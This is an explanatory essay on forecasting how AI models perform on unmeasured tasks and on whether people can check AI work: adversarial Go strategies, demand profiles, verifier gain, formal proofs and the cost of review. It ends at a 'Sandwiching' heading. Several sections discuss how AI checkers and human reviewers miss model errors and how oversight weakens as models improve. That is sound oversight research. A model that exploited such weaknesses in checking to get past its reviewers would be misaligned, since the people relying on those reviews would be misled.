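A win rate is an average over the opponents a program plays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary players, and that one opponent in a thousand uses the weak strategy and beats it 97% of the time. KataGo's overall win rate is still 98.9%. A test against typical opponents would almost certainly miss the problem, however many games it included, unless someone looked for it.

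The comparison with people is unfair in one respect, because the researchers trained their opponents against a frozen copy of the program, which could not learn from its defeats. A professional who lost to a strange strategy would study it before the next game. Nobody can play thousands of games against a frozen copy of a professional, so people may have similar weaknesses that no one has found. Still, superhuman strength did not protect Go programs from a weakness that amateurs can easily learn to avoid.

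Such a problem should also be relatively easy to fix in Go, because the rules are exact and an opponent can only make legal moves. Tseng and colleagues expect the problem to be harder in more open-ended work. Their evidence comes from one game, so it can't show how often other systems have similar weaknesses.

How much this matters depends on how the difficult cases arise. When a model picks bacterial colonies, its weaknesses don't affect which colonies it encounters, so the laboratory head can reasonably rely on its average accuracy. The average is a worse guide if she asks a model to rate 10,000 protein designs and makes only the one with the highest rating, because this choice favours designs that the model overrates. She should make and test several designs before she trusts its ratings.

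## Predict performance on a task nobody has measured

Most of the work the laboratory head might give a model has no benchmark. To predict how a model will do on such a task, she could use its overall score, compare the task's demands with the model's abilities, or watch the model answer a few questions and judge for herself how it would do on the rest.

### Predict from an overall score

Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict missing benchmark scores because they had other models' scores on the same benchmarks. Nobody has such scores for a new task, so their method can't predict performance on it, and item response theory can't estimate its difficulty.

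An overall score alone gives the same prediction for every task, which can be very wrong when tasks differ in difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that a small, 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 61.8% of the easier problems in OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, but only 13.3% of the harder ones. A forecaster therefore needs at least a difficulty rating for the new task, which an expert or a language model can provide.

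### Predict from a demand profile

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), rates each question on 18 dimensions. A single difficulty rating can't show whether a question is hard because it needs an obscure fact or a long calculation.

| Kind of demand | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Language and attention | Scanning for details, understanding language, expressing an answer |
| Reasoning | Logical, quantitative, spatial and physical, forming new concepts |
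| Monitoring one's own thinking | Finding the relevant information, thinking critically, knowing what one doesn't know |
| Social | Understanding other minds |
| Knowledge | Everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, applied sciences, social sciences and humanities |
| Features of the question | How unusual it is, how much work it takes |

#### Rate the question

OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each dimension from 0 to 5, following written descriptions of the levels. A demand is at level *l* if a group of 10^*l* people would have more than a 95% chance of including someone who could meet it. About 3% of people can therefore meet a level 2 demand, and about 3 in 100,000 can meet a level 5 demand. A nineteenth number records how hard it is to guess the answer.

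The ratings don't depend on how any model performs, so researchers can rate a question before a model has tried it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to estimate, before a model answers, the risk that it will fail.

GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of a human panel, scoring 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement, but some were far off. For example, the panel thought that a question about the results of fertilisation needed no knowledge of applied science, while GPT-4o rated that demand at level 4.

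#### Fit the model's ability curves

The researchers then give a model all 16,108 questions, which come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. For each dimension, they plot the share of questions the model gets right at each level from 1 to 5. They leave out any question with a higher level on another dimension, because that other demand might cause a failure.

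For example, a question about a population and a medical question about a 58-year-old man both have a demand of 2 for finding the relevant information. Only the population question counts towards that curve, because none of its demands is above 2, while the medical question has a demand of 5 for applied science.

The researchers fit a falling logistic curve to these points. The model's ability on the dimension is the area under the curve, which is usually close to the level at which the model gets half the questions right. A model with an ability of 4 therefore gets about half of the level-4 questions right.

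#### Combine abilities and demands

Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for turning abilities and demands into a predicted success rate *S*:

*S* = [(*p*₁^*r* + *p*₂^*r* + … + *p*₁₈^*r* + *g*^*r*) / 19]^(1/*r*)

Here *p*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ))), where *a*ᵢ is the model's ability on dimension *i* and *d*ᵢ is the question's demand on that dimension. The chance of guessing correctly is *g*. The parameter *r* controls how much the lowest terms pull down the average, and 0.25 worked best of the three values the researchers tried.

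The table applies the formula to the study's ratings of the medical question, using a hypothetical model with an ability of 4 on every dimension.

| Demand | Number of dimensions | *p* for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 4 (natural science) | 1 | 50% |
| 5 (applied science) | 1 | 27% |

If the question has ten answer options, *g* is 10%, and the formula predicts a 75% chance of success. Suppose the model knows almost no medicine, and its ability in applied science is 1 instead of 4. Its *p* for that dimension falls to 2%, but the overall prediction falls only to 69%. The other dimensions, including five on which the question demands nothing, keep the prediction high, even though the gap in knowledge would probably make the model get the question wrong.

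The formula also works poorly for open-ended questions. If nobody could guess the answer, *g* is zero, and the formula predicts only 81% even for a model with unlimited abilities.

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues instead use a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They train one for each model on the 19 ratings and the model's past successes and failures. A tree can learn that a single very high demand is enough to make the model fail. The forest doesn't use the ability scores, so its accuracy doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

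### How accurate the profiles were

The researchers tested the method on 15 language models, the most accurate of which was OpenAI's o1, now an old model. They scored the predictor by pairing questions a model got right with questions it got wrong, and measuring how often the predictor gave the one it got right a higher chance of success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

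The table shows averages weighted toward the more accurate models. For the single difficulty rating, the researchers asked GPT-4o how difficult each question was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the predictor uses | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only unusualness, amount of work and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
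| A single difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The full profile predicts performance clearly better than the single rating on familiar tasks, but more than half of that advantage disappears on new benchmarks. Its predicted success rates there were still more accurate, off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the single rating.

The profile's lead also varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with ratings from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, and got almost the same averages. On new benchmarks, the full profile scored 0.802 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o's single difficulty rating scored 0.733. For o1, the scores were 0.673 and 0.672. The profile had no lead for o1-mini either, or for the largest of the four small reasoning models the researchers tested.

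Current models resemble o1 more than GPT-4o because they reason at length before answering, so the profile's advantage may be smaller for them, although three models aren't enough to establish this. One possible reason for a smaller advantage is that the predictor has too many ratings to learn from. For o1, a predictor using only the six most useful ratings scored 0.737 on new benchmarks, much better than one using the full set. But the researchers chose those six partly by how well they worked on the same data, which inflates the score.

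Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says the profile predicts how models will perform "on any tasks – including unfamiliar ones". That claim goes well beyond the evidence, because all the tasks in the study are text questions that a program or another model can mark. The laboratory head could ask for a rating of her four-month plan, but the study gives her no reason to trust a prediction based on that rating. The plan may also need more work than any task in the study, and decision trees can't extrapolate past the highest demand in their training data.

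### Predict from human intuition

People often decide what to use a model for after trying it on a few questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies what it calls the *human generalisation function*, which is how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief that the model will answer another correctly.

Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to produce one.

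People revised their beliefs in fairly regular ways. BERT, a small language model trained on the judgements, predicted which pairs would change people's minds with an accuracy of 0.81, on the same kind of scale as in the table above. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT's predictions for random pairs suggest that people respond more to mistakes. The average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

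People also take account of difficulty. They learn little about whether a model can answer a hard chemistry question when it answers an easy question about colours correctly, but they are more likely to change their minds if it gets the easy question wrong. One participant who did so explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

This reasoning works well for judging people, because someone who can't do simple arithmetic probably can't do harder calculations either. But Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed a short arithmetic problem. It also solved a puzzle about three football players swapping positions but failed a nearly identical one. In both cases, participants who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

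A smaller experiment compared how well people predict the performance of models and of other people. Participants' confidence matched accuracy better when the answers came from people than from models. The experiment covered only school chemistry and logic puzzles, with answers from 15 people, so the result may not hold more widely.

#### Why a stronger model could do worse

Vafa and colleagues show that a model can answer more questions correctly than another and still do worse on the questions people give it. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A stronger model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, but wrongly assumes the stronger one can do all mathematics.

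Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the weaker model the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She gives the stronger model all 300, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. Its accuracy is lower, at 67%, but it produces twice as many correct answers. Using it is worse overall only if the harm from a wrong answer exceeds the benefit of a right one.

The evidence that this happens with actual models is much weaker than the argument. The researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe about 500 pairs of questions, then compared those estimates with eight models' answers. The score is higher when the estimates show confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. Nobody in the study assigned any work to the models.

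When both counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca had the lowest, at 0.466. When the researchers weighted mistakes for a cautious user, who would rely on a model only if 99% sure of it, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.392 to 0.379. That difference is small enough to be chance. At this setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that are wrong. The more reliable finding is that the simulated beliefs gave every model, on average, a roughly 60% chance of success on questions it then failed.

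Other research has found that people are poor at predicting models' mistakes. Zhou and colleagues report that a 2024 study in *Nature* found people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. They also cite a test by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. People have since had years of practice with better models. Their predictions may have improved, or they may still expect failures that newer models no longer make. For this reason, Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting new judgements over time.

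These studies did not compare people's predictions with those from demand profiles on the same questions, so they can't show which are more accurate. The laboratory head also knows far more about her own tasks than an online participant knows about a random exam question.

### Test the forecast before relying on it

The laboratory head can compare the three methods on tasks she can already grade. Suppose the thirty routine tasks she timed her staff on belong to six families, such as reading gels and planning dilutions. If she tests a method on a few tasks chosen at random, she will probably overestimate its accuracy, because she will have developed it on very similar tasks.

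Zhou and colleagues' set of questions has this problem. When they thinned out questions with nearly the same demands, 6,179 of the 16,108 remained. The predictor's accuracy fell from 0.838 on familiar tasks to 0.747 on new benchmarks, which suggests how much an easy test can overstate accuracy.

She should therefore set aside a whole family, such as all the gel tasks, and predict its results from the other five. She can repeat this for each family. Since the four-month plan is harder than any routine task, she should also set aside the hardest tasks and predict their results from the easier ones. Kordi and colleagues found that the benefits of training usually fade as the gap in difficulty grows, which is a reason to expect larger errors when predicting the hardest tasks.

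For each method, she can calculate the average squared error:

error = average of (predicted chance − result)²

A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. In an invented example, the model succeeds at one of five gel tasks. The one-number prediction is 70%, the model's overall success rate on the other families, and its mean squared error is 0.41. A demand profile that predicted 30% would have an error of 0.17. Always predicting 50% would have an error of 0.25, so in this example the one-number prediction is worse than a guess made with no information.

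A more complicated method is worth using only if it beats the one-number prediction in most of the families. Six families provide only six real tests, so she should ignore a small lead. She should also write down her predictions before she sees the results, because with 18 dimensions it is easy to find an explanation for almost any failure afterwards.

A list of confident predictions that turned out wrong is useful even when the average error is low. If a method gives the model a 90% chance of success on each of 20 tasks, she should expect about two failures. If the tasks are independent, six or more failures would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If most of the failures involve ambiguous images, she has found a weakness that the method misses, and she can lower her predictions for similar tasks.

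All of this requires tasks whose results she can grade. A method that accurately predicts how well an AI reads gels may still be wrong about how well it designs experiments, and she can't find out until she can tell a good plan from a bad one.

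## Decide whether a person could check the answer

Whether the laboratory head can tell a good plan from a bad one depends mainly on what checking the plan would involve. People can check an answer in four main ways.

| Way of checking | What the checker does | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Applies a short, exact test to the answer or to material supplied with it | Multiplying two proposed factors | The test may not match what the checker wanted |
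| Trial | Uses the answer and sees what happens | Running one of the planned experiments | Faults that the trial did not bring out |
| Comparison | Picks the best of several answers | Choosing between two plans | All of the answers may be bad |
| Expert judgement | Follows the reasoning and looks for mistakes | Refereeing a research proof | Whatever the expert overlooks |

If an answer comes with a certificate, meaning evidence that is easy to check, a person can verify it however large the AI's advantage in finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking two proposed factors takes a split second and doesn't require knowing how the solver found them.

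People can also check an answer by trial without understanding the method, but a trial takes as long as the process it tests and covers only the conditions someone tried.

Comparing answers is easier than checking each one separately, because the checker can assume that one is better. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), shows that a correct choice may prove little. They trained a small model to pick the right option on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions. It scored 41%, while guessing among the ten options would give 10%. People choosing between two plans may similarly respond to clues unrelated to whether the plans would work.

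Expert judgement is the most demanding way to check, because it can take as much competence as doing the work. *Ascertaining Learning* therefore recommends that students delegate to AI only as much as they can verify themselves. It also warns that step-by-step explanations help students when correct but make mistakes more persuasive.

Preparation can replace judgement with an easier check. The AI researcher Jason Wei makes this point in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. According to a Chinese summary on LimX Dynamics's technology blog (2026), his examples include writing an answer key for competition problems and thorough tests for a program. When Chandak and colleagues asked the large model DeepSeek-V3 to judge answers to mathematics problems without a key, its agreement with the true marks was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. With a key it reached 0.98, and a far smaller model reached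 0.97. However, someone has to solve the problems first to write the key.

To check the four-month plan, the laboratory head can recalculate the dilutions, try out an unfamiliar reagent, and compare two proposed orders for the experiments. Deciding whether the results would answer her scientific question takes expert judgement.

### What complexity theory shows

People who think checking is easier than doing often cite complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no questions that some method can always answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.

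One such question is whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, and the certificate is a completed grid. The checker confirms that the original clues are unchanged, then reads the 81 cells three times to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, meaning that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. Nobody has proved this, so *The Future of Facts* goes too far when it says that for many problems, producing a solution is "provably harder" than checking one.

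A proof would still leave several gaps in the argument that people can check an AI's work:

- **It would concern the worst cases.** A problem can be very hard in its worst cases and easy in most others. An ordinary computer solves a typical newspaper Sudoku almost instantly.
- **Only a "yes" needs a certificate.** A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a puzzle has none. Similarly, one failed experiment can show that a plan has a fault, while no single experiment can show that it has no faults.
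- **Polynomial time can be long.** A check whose steps grow with the tenth power of the problem's size is in polynomial time but is useless for most large problems.
- **NP includes only questions that have an exact test.** This is the most important gap. It is circular to argue from NP that work in general is easy to check, because NP leaves out everything without a quick, exact check. Nobody has written such a test for a good experimental plan.

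In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) instead sorts tasks by whether the available information settles the answer. He calls arithmetic and formal proofs "fully verifiable", medical diagnosis "ideally verifiable" because more tests could settle it, and creative writing "unverifiable" because its quality depends partly on taste. This helps identify what information a checker is missing, such as that one incubator runs warm, but it doesn't measure how hard the check is. The wording of an unsolved conjecture already determines whether it is true, but mathematicians may need years to check a proposed proof.

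### When producing an answer is easier than judging one

If a question has exactly one right answer, checking an answer is rarely harder than producing one, because anyone who can solve the problem can compare their answer with the one given. This argument fails when a question has many right answers, because the checker's answer may differ from one that is equally good.

Chandak and colleagues compare producing an answer to throwing a dart. The larger the board, the easier it is to hit, though its exact edge may be hard to trace. If someone tries answers at random,

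average number of tries = number of possible answers / number of right answers

If one answer in five is right, it takes five tries on average to find a right one. But someone who has to judge an arbitrary answer may get one that is close to the line between right and wrong.

One of their examples uses graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A person can easily produce two graphs with different structures by giving one an extra line. If someone else supplies two large graphs with the same number of lines, telling whether their structures differ can be much harder. But a question can have many right answers and still be easy to judge. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and a person can tell whether a number is odd from its last digit.

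Computer programs are a more extreme example. Anyone can write a short program that stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. A buyer can reject any program she can't check and ask for a simpler one. This is a good approach because she needs only one acceptable program. But she may reject the best programs along with the bad ones, and there may be no simple program that meets her needs.

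According to the LimX Dynamics summary, Wei notes that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and that a scientific hypothesis is easy to propose but may take years to test.

### A shortcut for checking matrix products

It can be hard to tell whether a task has an easy check, even in mathematics. Rūsiņš Freivalds published one for matrix multiplication in the 1970s, but *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) says that checking matrix multiplication, unlike checking Sudoku, offers "no such shortcut".

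Suppose an AI claims that *C* is the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. The checker doesn't need to multiply *A* by *B*:

1. Choose a vector *r* whose entries are randomly 0 or 1.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Reject *C* if the two final vectors differ.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the AI's answer, *C*, has 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (1, 1), the checker finds that *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93) but *Cr* is (41, 94), which exposes the mistake. With *r* = (1, 0), she gets (19, 43) both times and misses it.

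A wrong *C* has at least one wrong entry. Switching the matching entry of *r* between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two final vectors, so the vectors can match for at most one of the two values. Each random vector therefore has at least a 50% chance of exposing a wrong product. After 20 independent vectors, the chance of missing the error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

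Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the ordinary way takes about *n*³ steps, where a step is one multiplication and one addition. Each round of the test takes about 3*n*² steps. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the multiplication takes a billion steps and 20 rounds of the test take 60 million, about 17 times fewer. With fewer than 60 rows, 20 rounds take longer than redoing the multiplication. But if the checker draws the entries of *r* from a million possible values instead of two, one round gives about the same certainty as 20 rounds with two values.

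The AI must not know the random numbers in advance, or it could produce a wrong matrix that passes. With that precaution, the test works however capable the AI is. The models that Lu and colleagues tested may not have used this method, so their poor results on matrix products don't show that the products are inherently hard to check.

### What a formal proof leaves for a person to check

In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so a computer can check it. A person can then accept a proof without understanding it or trusting its source, as long as she trusts the program that checks it. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of slides on automated reasoning, recommends relying on a weak checker that accepts only small steps, because it is easier to trust than a powerful one. Several checkers can also test one another's work.

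A valid proof shows that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but not that the statement is the one people wanted to prove. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list, and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that deletes every item meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The company should also have required that the output contain the same items as the input.

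Contradictory assumptions are another danger, because any conclusion can be proved from them. A formula that looks like ordinary algebra also may not mean what a mathematician would expect. In the proof language Lean, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero by convention.

The machine checks only the facts that someone thought to state, so a person has to read the definitions, the assumptions and the conclusion. For a famous theorem, that may mean reading a few lines rather than the thousands in the proof. For software it can take much longer, because a full description of what a program should do may be nearly as long as the program. Keles, in a blog post on checking software, doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for one system.

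Formal proof would help the laboratory head very little. It could show that a sample size follows from her statistical assumptions, but no axioms determine how her cells will behave.

### Which tasks models find easier to check than to do

Researchers have compared checking and doing mostly by using language models for both. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks. In most of their comparisons, one model solved the problems and a model, sometimes the same one, judged whether each answer was right. They measured how useful the checker was by its *verifier gain*:

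gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The checker then accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the model's original 60%. A checker that accepted everything would have a gain of zero.

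Gains were higher on Sudoku, a logic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems than on matrix products and questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge. Lu and colleagues argue that checking an answer to the knowledge questions takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

The Sudoku result should also apply to people, because it comes from the structure of the puzzle. The result for knowledge questions applies less well, because the models worked from memory, while a person can look up a date or a melting point in a minute.

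Models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, and the strongest models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. The study can't show whether people have the same bias, but it suggests that a person who uses an AI to help her check should choose one from a different family than the AI that did the work.

#### Steps in competition proofs

Long proofs are harder to judge. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that three leading models of the time had written to problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human experts graded all 1,860 steps and found 58% of them correct. The grading took more than 500 hours including repeated reviews, or over two and a half hours per solution, even though the experts could refer to the official solutions.

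The researchers then had 29 models check the steps. GPT-5 did best, averaging 86.5% across its accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones. Weaker models accepted almost every step. Llama 3.3 70B's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. In one case, a model proved a general claim for only a single value, and the checker accepted this without mentioning the gap.

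Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking is easier than solving. Three models checked their own solutions, and each agreed with the experts on a larger share of steps than it had got right. The researchers found this encouraging, but the comparison favours checking. A model that got 58% of its steps right could approve all of them and still agree with the experts on 58%, without finding a single mistake.

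The models that were better at hard mathematics were generally also better at finding mistakes, which suggests that checking a proof takes some of the skill needed to write one. This is probably true of people too. The models did better when they reasoned for longer, but taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick judgements from one model hardly helped. A laboratory head might reasonably prefer one careful reviewer to several hurried ones, though the study didn't test this with people. All these models are now old, so newer ones may catch more mistakes.

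#### Facts that models recognise but can't recall

Recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. *The Future of Facts* describes how researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

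GPT-5.4, a leading commercial model, showed the same difference. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When asked to judge proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average of 84%. Random guessing would average 50% on this second task, and correcting for that lowers the 84% to about 68%. The gap between recognition and recall is therefore closer to 18 points than 34.

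When asked whether an answer is correct, models also tend to accept one that was correct at a different time. After the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new one as correct. On music charts, leading models were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten.

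People also recognise names they can't recall, so some of this may carry over. But a checker who relies on familiarity may approve an outdated protocol because she remembers it. She also can't recognise unpublished results, which the four-month plan is supposed to produce.

### Whether evaluation is generally easier than generation

The experiments don't settle what is true of work in general. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike defends the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He accepts that people are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but argues that if a second AI points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than find it unaided.

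This argument is strong for faults that someone has pointed out, because the person has a certificate for each one. It is weaker when the second AI finds nothing. The program may be correct, or both AIs may have missed the same bug, and the person has no certificate that the program is free of faults.

Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. He believes AI will be easiest to train on tasks that are easy to verify. The LimX Dynamics summary lists his conditions: there is an objective right answer, a check takes seconds, people can check many answers at once, the result closely tracks an answer's quality, and it can rank answers by how good they are. The four-month plan fails the conditions on speed and volume. Even Instagram meets the conditions only for what a visitor can see, such as whether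 photos load, and not for whether the site stores passwords safely.

In the discussion of his essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), the researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth online) argues that people usually fail when they outsource thinking they could not do themselves. He thinks outsourcing mostly succeeds when the client could have done the work, the product is standardised, or the client only needs to look good to people who aren't experts. Patients are poor at checking doctors' work, for instance, but other doctors have some idea of what should work.

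One commenter replied that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, could not design an iPhone alone, but Apple still makes them. Wentworth answered that what matters is whether a leader could do any single part of the work. He guessed that Steve Jobs more or less could, and that this is why Apple hasn't had a comparable success under Cook. This is speculation about one company, and many other things changed at the same time.

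Another commenter pointed to products that were hard to make but easy to test. Anyone could see that Apollo 11 had landed on the Moon, and an ordinary clinical trial showed that the new COVID-19 vaccines worked. King Louis XV of France could offer plenty of money for a smallpox vaccine, but his doctors had no standard way to test whether a treatment worked. On this view, a client doesn't need the maker's expertise if she can state the result she wants and test for it. Wentworth mostly agreed.

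Wentworth's best example was his uncle, who hired someone to make an app for his septic-tank business and got a slow, buggy one. A critic observed that the uncle could notice this without knowing how to program. Wentworth replied that his uncle did need to know how to program to tell a good developer from a bad one before hiring one.

Both are right, because they are talking about different checks. The uncle could judge the finished app by trying it, but he lacked the expertise to judge the developer beforehand. Trial is enough when failures are visible, minor and reversible, as they mostly are with a customer list, but it is a poor safeguard when a fault stays hidden or the first failure does great damage. Even if evaluation is easier than generation, it can still be hard. A proof that takes ten years to find might take one year to check, which is still more than most people could manage.

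### What checking costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of checking AI's work will increasingly limit what people can use it for. Computing power and accumulated knowledge reduce the cost of having an AI do a task. The cost of checking falls more slowly, because it depends on people's time and on how long results take to appear. The paper divides work into four zones based on these two costs.

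| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Chat, images and short pieces of code may have been the first popular uses of AI because people could check the output in seconds. Longer and more important tasks are more likely to fall into the Runaway Risk Zone, where a company may profit from using work that nobody has checked. Using AI to check AI can create false confidence if both miss the same errors.

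This is a theory, and the size of the gap between the two costs is a matter for measurement. People can also make checking cheaper, as Freivalds did for matrix products. But the theory explains well why a possible check may never happen. A check is worth its price only if

*p* × (1 − *f*) × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of the check. The *false acceptance rate*, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes as right. The formula leaves out the cost of rejecting good answers.

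Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four-month plan would cost $120,000 in staff time and materials, all wasted if the plan is bad, and that 30% of such plans are bad. An expert review costs $4,000 and misses half of the bad plans. It saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × $120,000, or $18,000, which is well worth the $4,000. About 18% of the plans that pass are still bad.

A three-month rehearsal of the most important experiments might catch every bad plan. But if it costs $90,000, the laboratory can't justify it, because even a perfect check saves only $36,000 on average. The laboratory could check the plan this thoroughly in principle, but doing so is too expensive. If a bad plan would instead lead to a $5 million study of a useless drug, the rehearsal would be well worth the cost.

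The number of answers also matters. If a review takes 20 hours and the model writes 100 plans in an afternoon, reviewing them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one expert's work. The laboratory head could first use a program to reject plans with impossible volumes or missing materials, but expert time would still limit how many of the rest she could consider.

She can also ask for a plan that is cheaper to check. Suppose the model puts a two-week experiment first, designed to expose a false central assumption. If the experiment catches 80% of bad plans, she loses about $14,000 instead of $120,000 on each one it catches, which saves roughly $25,000 per plan on average across good and bad plans. When the plan is good, the experiment adds almost no cost, because her staff would have had to run it anyway.

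## Test the people who do the checking

When the laboratory head decided an expert review was worth $4,000, she assumed the reviewer misses half of the bad plans. If the reviewer misses 95% of them, the review saves only $1,800 on average and she should not pay for it. To find out how many bad plans her reviewers miss, she has to test them on answers that someone has already marked.

### Design the test

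The test needs known results that neither the model nor the reviewers have seen. Her group has probably run experiments that it never published. She could ask the model to predict how each one turned out, check the predictions against the group's records, and give reviewers a mixture of right and wrong predictions to judge. The reviewers should be the people who will do the checking later, with the time they will have then. Results from a professor who spends an afternoon on each answer would show little about how well a junior scientist will do in 20 minutes.

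She should record each reviewer's false acceptance rate and *false rejection rate*, the share of right answers the reviewer turns down. A single accuracy score can rank reviewers in the wrong order. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who catches 70% of its errors and rejects 10% of its right answers decides correctly 89% of the time, while a reviewer who approves everything unread decides correctly 95% of the time.

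Some people should also answer the questions without the AI. People checking the AI have to score higher than both this group and the AI alone. If they don't, even a good score may come entirely from the AI or entirely from what they already knew.

The number of wrong answers limits how precisely the test can measure a reviewer's catch rate. Two hundred answers from an AI that is right 99% of the time contain about two mistakes, which is too few for a useful estimate. Even with 40 mistakes, if a reviewer catches 28, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 55% to 82%. The laboratory head will need to gather the model's mistakes from a much larger set of answers or plant some herself, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot.

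### A better AI with a worse checker

The error rate among accepted answers depends on both the AI and the checker. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *f* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = *p* × *f* / [*p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)]

The table applies this to 1,000 answers in two invented cases.

| | AI that is right 95% of the time | AI that is right 99% of the time |
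|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers produced | 50 | 10 |
| Share of wrong answers the checker catches | 70% | 10% |
| Share of right answers the checker rejects | 10% | 10% |
| Right answers accepted | 855 | 891 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 9 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Checking lowers the error rate only if the checker rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. She does this with the weaker AI, and checking cuts the error rate from 5% to 1.7%. With the better AI, she rejects a tenth of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, so the error rate is 1.0% whether or not she checks.

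A manager who looked only at the accepted answers would see the error rate fall from 1.7% to 1.0% and might credit the review, though the whole improvement came from the AI. If the checker still caught 70% of the errors, about 0.3% of accepted answers would be wrong. The check also now discards 99 good answers for each error it catches, up from about three.

The drop in the catch rate is invented, but a similar drop could easily happen, because a better AI has probably stopped making the mistakes that are easiest for people to notice.

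### Sandwiching

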